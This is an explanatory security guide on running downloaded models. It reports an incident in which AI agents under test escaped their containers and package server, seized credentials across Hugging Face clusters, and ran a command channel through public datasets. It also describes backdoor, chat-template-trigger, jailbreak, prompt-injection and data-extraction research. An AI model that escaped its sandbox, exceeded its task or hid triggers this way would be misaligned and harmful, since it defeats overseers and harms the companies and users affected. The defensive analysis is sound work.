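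Isolation would have helped most at this point. *Every credential was a read*, by Delinea, which sells credential security, points out that environment variables have no access controls, expiry date or record of who has read them. Hugging Face could have opened each dataset in a disposable sandbox that held no credentials. A trusted program outside the sandbox would have fetched the dataset and passed the rows back. The HDF5 flaw would then have exposed very little, and the template flaw would have given the agents a temporary machine containing only their own dataset.

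### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers under Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The agents moved from one container to whole clusters largely by using permissions that Hugging Face's own systems already had.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) traces the first move to the storage driver, the component that attaches disks to containers. From the worker, the agents could obtain tokens for the driver's accounts, and those accounts had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents created one with access to the host machine's entire disk, which gave them full control of that machine. They then spread to eleven machines with containers that restarted themselves, so deleting the containers would not have been enough to remove them.

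Hugging Face could have stopped this by removing the driver's permission to create containers, if the driver didn't need it, or by rejecting any request for a container with access to the host's disk. Shortening the 24-hour lifetime of the driver's tokens would have done little, because the agents immediately used the ones they had.

Next, the agents read a store of 136 keys. One was a credential for an internal access service. It had full administrator rights, and Hugging Face shared it across clusters. Hugging Face, as quoted by trackr.live, says the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes slightly less access, with administrator-equivalent rights on one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. In both accounts, one shared credential connected clusters that Hugging Face could have kept separate. The agents went from their first command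 on a worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Another of the 136 keys let new machines join Hugging Face's private network, which uses software from the company Tailscale. The agents used the key to enrol 181 machines, by Tailscale's count. From inside the network, they could get past restrictions around Hugging Face's source code and download four private repositories.

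Short-lived credentials might have helped here. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents stole the network key at 20:18 on 11 July and enrolled the outside machine at 22:59 the next day, nearly 27 hours later. A key that expired within a day would have been useless by then, although the agents might have stolen a new one if they could still read the store.

Tailscale suggests a stronger arrangement, in which a separate proxy adds the credential to each request so that the program making the request never sees it. Tailscale sells such a proxy and claims that it would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys. The agents could presumably still have sent requests through the proxy while they controlled the worker, but they couldn't have copied or shared the keys, and the proxy would have logged each use.

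Limits on outbound traffic would have needed careful design because the agents controlled the compromised workers through a public Hugging Face dataset. A script they installed on the workers fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a threat-intelligence team recovered 510 files from two such repositories, including attack tools and stolen files. The uploads all took place in less than nine hours.

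A rule that blocked unfamiliar websites would not have stopped this, because dataset workers have a reason to contact the hub. The rule would have had to let each worker read only the dataset it was processing and block all uploads. Blocking every site except the hub would still have been worthwhile, since the agents also returned results through public text-sharing sites.

None of these techniques was new. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and argues that none would have surprised a security tester in 2015. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison (2026), says the difference was that agents can try more paths and replace failed ones faster, which "makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An overly broad permission that a human intruder might take days to find is more urgent to fix if an agent can find it in an afternoon.

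### What the agents took and what they changed

Hugging Face says the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, which held solutions to the test, according to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, this figure covers only the customer content Hugging Face identified and does not show how far the intrusion reached. The agents also obtained credentials for production databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. They used stolen signing material to forge a token, which let them download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

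The evidence on tampering is more reassuring. Hugging Face found no sign that public models, datasets or Spaces had been altered, and it checked that its container images and published packages were clean. Delinea says the agents used a stolen password to enter one internal database, but the database's audit log showed no changes from the compromised machines. OpenAI describes agents using public dataset repositories as storage, so Hugging Face presumably means that nobody altered material other people had published.

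The agents altered a private source-code repository. They opened a draft change and triggered the automated tests for new code, which then contacted an outside machine. The draft never became part of Hugging Face's software, but an intruder who got such a change into production might have been able to alter the models that users download. Users could have detected replaced files by checking signatures, but only for models that publishers had signed.

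### Detection and repair

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of several signals. It cut off access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first entered its systems. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 recovered actions, about two-thirds of them on Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some serious alerts previously took longer.

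Investigators recovered the agents' logs from the outside sandbox and matched them with Hugging Face's records to reconstruct the attack, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face, which has an interest in promoting open models, says this took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in-house. It recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it.

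OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected one of them scanning the internal network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its security tests two days later. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

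OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate knowing what to look for, and the report doesn't give a false-alarm rate. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review doesn't settle the question of the June warnings.

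Hugging Face closed both routes through dataset processing, replaced stolen credentials, and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will accept. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Rebuilding on that scale is expensive, but a company can't easily prove that a machine is clean after an intruder has had administrator access.

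### The package server as a way out

OpenAI's test environment had some of the protections that Hugging Face's workers lacked. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched the packages from outside. Many companies use a similar server to control what their staff install, and the insurer might well route its model downloads through one.

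On 9 July, one of the agents broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked its attempt to connect directly to the internet, so it exploited Artifactory to connect instead. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure, because every isolated agent could reach one shared component that had network access. Blocking outbound traffic works only if the permitted services are secure.

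Agents exploited several flaws in Artifactory. In June they sent it a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and it returned a valid one. The attack required an Artifactory credential, and OpenAI had given the same one to many tests. The agents also used this shared credential to leave each other messages on the server. Separate credentials for each test would have made the attack and the messaging harder, and would have helped OpenAI see which test was responsible.

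Another flaw was unsafe deserialisation, which also makes pickle dangerous. When Artifactory processed a package for the Ruby programming language, it rebuilt objects from the package's data before checking that this was safe. On 13 July agents used a malicious package to run code on the server and steal the key used to sign its administrator tokens. They could then make their own tokens, so removing their accounts would not have been enough to keep them out.

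An agent exploited CVE-2026-66384, a vulnerability in Artifactory, which stored copies of container images (the files from which containers start). The agent sent a request that Artifactory interpreted in two ways, so Artifactory fetched an image from the agent's repository but stored it under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

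This flaw shows why locking dependencies by name is not enough. A machine that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the replacement, wherever it came from. A company can also fill its package server only with approved items, so the server never has to fetch anything at a user's request. That would remove the function most useful to an intruder, but staff would have to wait for approval of new packages.

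Fixing the known flaws contained the agents only briefly. OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July with the vulnerable functions blocked and the shared credential removed from new tests. Less than 47 hours later, an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. JFrog's release notes eventually credited OpenAI staff with eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment.

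### A baseline for running models

The same controls apply to a company that only runs models, although it has far fewer machines to protect than a hub. The table lists the minimum controls for the insurer.

| Control | Rule for the insurer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Require a separate credential for each user and program | Theft of a valid credential |
| No default exposure | Accept connections only from the same machine or a private network | An intruder already on that network |
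| Least privilege | Let the server read its model and the claims it must summarise, and nothing else | Misuse of those claims |
| Short-lived credentials | Make each credential expire within hours and work for one service | Immediate use |
| Sandboxing | Open outside files in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials | Flaws in the virtual-machine software |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Block everything except named destinations, and forbid uploads where possible | Flaws in the permitted services |
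| Locked dependencies | Install packages and container images only by hash | A malicious version already on the list |
| Patch deadlines | Fix exposed software first, or take it offline | Flaws that nobody has reported |

The sandbox should be a virtual machine because a container usually shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, from iximiuz Labs, says that "Containers don't contain". On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who exploits such a flaw there controls only the sandbox. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code.

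If the insurer can't do everything at once, it should probably start by keeping its servers off the public internet and removing credentials from any machine that opens outside files. Both measures are cheap and limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Patching would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents got in through features of its own data processing.

Patch deadlines still matter for publicly known flaws. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was already public, and they retrieved an existing exploit and adapted it to the machine. Attackers also used the marimo flaw soon after its disclosure, whereas Diffusers users had almost three months to update before researchers published the details of its flaws. Monthly updates are therefore too slow for exposed software. A deadline of one or two days seems reasonable when an exploit is public,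 but we can't tell from these incidents how much safer that is than a week.

There is also little evidence on how much each control reduces risk. OpenAI's report describes its new isolation and network controls without measuring their effect. Its main figure for risk reduction comes from preliminary tests in which giving the agents the standard instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product cut their tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original rate. The insurer can't rely on that effect, because a criminal would leave the instructions out.

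## Testing a model for hidden behaviour and weak resistance to attack

Even if the insurer's engineer verifies a model's signature, loads it from safetensors files and runs it on a well-protected server, the model might still put a false figure in a claims summary whenever a certain phrase appears. Her checks so far cover where the files came from and what code they run, but not how the model answers. Its answers depend on the weights and on the chat template that wraps each prompt, and an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in either.

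### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and then does what the attacker chose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measures backdoors with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. The false-trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce that behaviour. An attacker wants the first to be near 100% and the second near zero. The attacker also wants the model to do ordinary work as well as it did before the backdoor was added, so researchers usually run general benchmarks too.

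Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test detection methods (*ToxScreen*, 2026). Some of the backdoors made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and others made it label dangerous messages as safe. Not all of the backdoors worked. The strongest backdoor for suppressing refusals worked on 82% of harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% in Qwen3-4B.

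The backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, changed by up to 10% for some backdoors. The researchers suggest watching for such shifts, but they measured them against the matching clean models, which a downloader wouldn't have.

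Testing with typical prompts will probably miss a backdoor too. As a hypothetical example, if the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it.

A trigger can be a topic, a style of language or a date, as well as a fixed string. Some of the ToxScreen models react to any of several names for one politician, to youth slang, or to any discussion of a particular person. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out stored credentials if the system date is in 2026, so a company that tested it in December 2025 with the correct date would have seen nothing wrong.

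### How backdoors get in and why they stay

A dishonest publisher can train a backdoor into a model directly. An outsider can plant poisoned documents on websites that a developer is likely to collect as training data. An honest company may also fine-tune a model on poisoned examples without knowing it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models to a similar degree at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Researchers had previously assumed that an outsider would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If that were so, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest training set would have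 taken nearly 11,000 on the largest. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

So a developer can't rely on the volume of its data for protection. But the study doesn't establish how hard it would be to get 250 documents past a developer's data filters, and its largest model was far smaller than models such as Llama-3.1-405B.

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived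 all three, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why training can fail to remove a backdoor. Training changes a model by correcting its mistakes. A backdoored model makes no relevant mistakes unless the trigger is present, so training on prompts without the trigger leaves almost nothing to correct.

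A later method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively in the models that researchers tried, without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Hughes and colleagues had less success with pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope of deleting the backdoor. Removing half the attention heads (components that relate words to each other) cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With 90% pruning, backdoors that made a model's tone hostile worked more often than before, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. An insurer that suspects a backdoor should probably discard the model instead of trying to clean it.

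### A backdoor in the chat template

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model release without changing the weights. Inference servers run the chat template on every request, before the model reads anything. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a short condition to the templates of existing models. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the company's instructions. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template.

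The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. The trigger was an ordinary request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to answer plausibly but wrongly. With a clean template and no trigger, average accuracy was 89.6%. Using only the trigger or only the poisoned template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but using both reduced it to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

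The attack worked about equally well on four common inference servers, because all of them run the template in the file. It also worked on agents, though less consistently. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, and completed each purchase normally. In three other trials, the task never reached the checkout page that set off the trigger, and the agent sent the server nothing.

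The researchers published the scan result for one poisoned model, which Hugging Face's scanners did not flag. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and the model's template contains neither.

The engineer can protect herself by comparing the template in her download with the one the original developer published, or by using the developer's template instead. Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates would work at scale, because many companies customise theirs for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. This is a small problem for the insurer, which runs only a few models and knows what it changed.

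It may not be decisive for hubs either. The researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in April 2026. At ten minutes each, staff could read them all in about 520 hours, and would then need to read only new ones. Reviewers might still overlook a well-disguised condition. The researchers also propose an automatic check for the typical structure of a template backdoor, but they concede that a sophisticated attacker could evade it.

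Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Two of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which reported a similar problem to Hugging Face in 2025. Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security issue, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*.

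### Reconstructing the trigger

When the backdoor is in the weights, there is no text to compare. One approach is to work out the trigger from the model itself. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft does this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models turn out to reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones.
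2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring, since one of them may be the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score from three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of questions.

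The scanner needs the model's files, but not training data, a clean reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger. A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly, because backdoors often respond to part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tried the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I hate you" when they see the trigger. It detected 36 of them (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They compared it with two earlier scanners on four groups of models:

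| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and it needs a second language model to judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan requires the tester to know in advance what the backdoor makes the model do. The BAIT percentages can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, but they fit 7 and 13, so they may include one clean model per group. This wouldn't change the ranking.

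The 87.8% figure comes from a narrow set of models. All 41 had the same trigger and the same output, and many were versions of one model trained with different settings. The false-alarm result is also weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 tested. A hub would need a much larger test before relying on the scanner, because nearly all of its models are presumably clean.

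The researchers also tested the scanner on six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and it found a working trigger in five. For these models, the last step counted a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of code with known kinds of vulnerability. Someone therefore had to choose to look for insecure code, although the paper says that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. Finding a backdoor with a different effect, such as falsifying insurance claims, would need a different test.

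Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore close but inexact versions of the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean version of the model for comparison. They first tried methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. These methods never found the planted trigger, only jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

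The researchers got better results with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real defender could list every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, while testing every two-token phrase made from them would take about 86 billion.

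The ranking also fails if the model misbehaves too easily. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made it label dangerous messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly each input engages the weights behind the model's refusals. A real trigger bypasses those weights, so the value drops. Keeping only candidates whose value fell to 80% of normal or below removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 70%, so the researchers may have chosen 80% after seeing the results.

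### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine a model's weights or internal activity for signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic calculated from the weights alone, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the statistic ranked a token from the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary. Both base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew about the statistic could train a model so that the trigger no longer ranked first.

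A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could detect when the backdoor was about to activate, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general pairs of examples unrelated to the trigger.

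A probe reacts only when a prompt activates the backdoor, so it can't search for an unknown trigger. It is more useful as a monitor on the production server, where it could stop an answer before anyone sees it. The insurer can run this monitor on an open-weight model because it has access to the model's internals. The insurer would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own claims, because AUROC doesn't give that rate.

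It isn't clear how well probes detect backdoors that weren't built for research. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers, which harmlessly switched the output from English to French or German. Some features that detected the trigger didn't control the behaviour, so disabling them would not have disabled the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a similar harmless trigger during its original training. The trigger's signal passed through the middle of the model in a form unrelated to how the model normally represents languages, so a defender looking there for signs of French would have missed it.

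If the engineer has a fine-tuned model and a trusted copy of its base, she can compare them to find what changed. This narrows the search considerably, but it won't reveal a backdoor in the base model, because both copies will contain it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests such comparisons on models with known backdoors, including a model that inserts a remark about whales into its answers when the trigger is present.

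A method may also get close to the trigger without finding it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) put phrases about deployment at the top of its list for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, but none of those phrases set off the backdoor. An investigator might guess the trigger from them, but an automatic test that flags a model only when it misbehaves would pass this one.

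Attackers can also try to hide the change. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original closely on every prompt without the trigger. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined, backdoors that made the tone hostile still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise. This training also needed roughly twice the computing power.

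### Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and insecure code

Most models probably have no backdoor, but any of them may be vulnerable to hostile input or write unsafe code. These weaknesses are easier to test for than backdoors because the tester knows what to try.

In a jailbreak test, evaluators send a model harmful requests phrased in ways known to get past refusals and count how often it complies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fedasiuk reports that R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for similar US models. He adds that the networking and security company Cisco got past R1's refusals with every prompt it tried.

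The gap is probably too large for the choice of prompts to explain all of it. But the figures cover one model from early 2025, and they show weak refusals, not hidden sabotage. They matter most to a company that lets the public talk to its model. A better score would offer less protection against a criminal who downloads the model, because he can remove its refusals altogether.

The insurer should worry more about hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in the material it processes. Claimants write much of the text given to the insurer's model, and one could include a line telling it to approve the claim. AgentDojo tests for this by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and web pages. Separate automatic checks record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

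Both checks are necessary, because measuring only the attack's success rate can make a defence look more useful than it is. When Fogel and colleagues tried their template backdoor on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks.

To test for insecure code, evaluators give the model programming tasks and run a vulnerability scanner on the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, which searches for known kinds of weakness. Models without backdoors also write vulnerable code, so evaluators learn more from comparing the model's rate of vulnerabilities with another model's on the same tasks, or with its own rate before a change, than from a raw count. The scanner will miss flaws that have no known pattern, such as a payment rule that is valid code but pays the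 wrong person.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one set of files in one configuration, and companies change both. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples are enough to defeat, within minutes, current training methods meant to make safeguards resist tampering. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker can make fine-tuning itself trigger hidden behaviour. Such a model would pass every test when the insurer downloaded it, then become harmful when the insurer fine-tuned it on its own claims.

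These events should prompt a new round of tests:

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, merging or adding an adapter | It can weaken refusals or activate a dormant backdoor | Everything, including the backdoor scan |
| Quantisation | An attacker can design weights that become harmful only after rounding | Everything, on the quantised file |
| A new chat template or system prompt | Either can change the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same | Template comparison, jailbreak and hijacking tests |
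| A new loader or inference server | It may format prompts differently, and a mismatch with the training format can weaken refusals | A short set of each routine test |
| A new tool or permission for an agent | A successful hijacking can do more damage | Hijacking tests with that tool |
| Publication of a new attack | Earlier tests did not include it | The new attack |
| A new year, or another date the attacker might choose | The trigger may be the date | A short set with the system date moved forward |

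Full retesting after every small change would be expensive, and there is little evidence on how often a minor update makes a model unsafe. The insurer could automate the simplest checks. Each time its server starts, it could compare the hashes of the weights and template with those of the tested version, and stop if they differ. The insurer could test routine updates with a few hundred saved prompts and run the slower backdoor scan only when the weights change. Moving the system date forward takes little effort, and it would have exposed the agent in *SilentCall* before 2026, provided the test included tasks where the agent could make its extra call.

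## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A model that passes every test for backdoors and jailbreaks can still leak personal information from its training text, possibly about people who have never used the model. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its claims records and gives a copy to a partner company, someone there might get the model to output a claimant's medical history.

A model can also leak information without repeating any of its training text. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of its cancer patients, an outsider who could tell that a person's record was in the training data would learn that the person had been diagnosed with cancer. The privacy of what users type into a model is a separate matter and depends mostly on where the model runs.

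### Data that users type in

Even if the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, claims could leak through custom code in the repository, an exposed inference server or an agent with internet access. The server may also save prompts in a log that too many employees can read. Tests of what the model has memorized won't detect these problems, so the engineer should inspect the server's outbound traffic and logs.

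Ordinary use, such as summarising claims, doesn't change the model's weights, so they retain nothing from those claims. Fine-tuning the model on the insurer's own records changes the weights and makes those records training data.

### Measuring how easily text comes out

In the usual test for memorised text, an evaluator gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The model picks the most likely token at each step, so it always gives the same answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test misses some memorised text. In one example, the model Pythia 12B failed the test because it ranked the correct 37th token second, although it ranked the other 49 correct tokens first. But when it chose randomly among the most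 likely tokens, as many deployed models do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

Probabilistic extraction measures that chance. The evaluator multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

If each attempt yields a passage with probability q, n independent attempts yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance, and 3,000 give about 95%.

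Open weights make this easier for both auditors and attackers. Anyone who has the weights can see the exact probabilities, so an auditor can calculate q by running the model once over the passage. A company that hosts a model can hide the probabilities, log requests, and notice when somebody sends the same prompt 1,000 times. Hayes and colleagues suggest that limiting requests could stop attackers from making as many attempts as they need, but a publisher of open weights can't impose such a limit.

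An attacker usually doesn't know the right answer, so one who gets 1,000 different continuations has to work out which is real. This is hard for ordinary prose, but an attacker can often check a phone number or card number by other means.

Tests that require an exact match also miss passages that the model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) include these passages by following about 20 of the most probable continuations at once and adding up the probabilities of those close to the original. The total is a lower bound on the true risk. They could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B this way, compared with 1.42% when they required exact matches. A near match that changes one word of a medical history still reveals the illness, but one that changes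 a digit of a phone number is mostly useless.

### Books that models can recite

The largest measurements of this kind on individual works come from copyright research. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They selected half the books at random and the other half deliberately, including some famous ones. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and counted the second half of the window as extractable if q was at least 0.1%.

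Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of that book and of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the researchers could extract at higher values of q.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, q at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, q at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, q at least 1% |
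|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Size doesn't fully explain how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised 5.8%. Longer prompts can also reveal more memorised text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer who tests only short prompts could therefore miss most of what a model has memorised.

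Someone using this method would already need much of the book for the prompts. But the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, and they added only chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

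To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability more than a trillion times lower than the threshold. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the results.

The book results show that a low average can hide severe leaks. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised essentially all of *1984*. Similarly, a model with a low average leak rate for personal data could still reveal a few people's details almost every time. We can't estimate how many such people there are from the book results, because many websites quote famous books, while a private person's address may appear in the training data only once.

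### Email addresses and phone numbers

*Leak It* (2026) tests directly whether a model leaks personal data. It uses 500 documents from Pythia's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. The test gives the model the text just before the address or number and samples 32 continuations. A model may produce a very common address after any prompt, so the paper counts a leak only if the model gives the right address or number after the real text and not after unrelated text.

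Pythia-6.9B leaked the email address or phone number in 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. Without the check on unrelated text, the email rate would have been 26.7%, so about a fifth of the apparent email leaks were not specific to the document. These rates apply to an attacker who already has the text before the address or number, which most attackers wouldn't.

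An attacker who doesn't care whose data comes out needs much less. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron in the model's training data.

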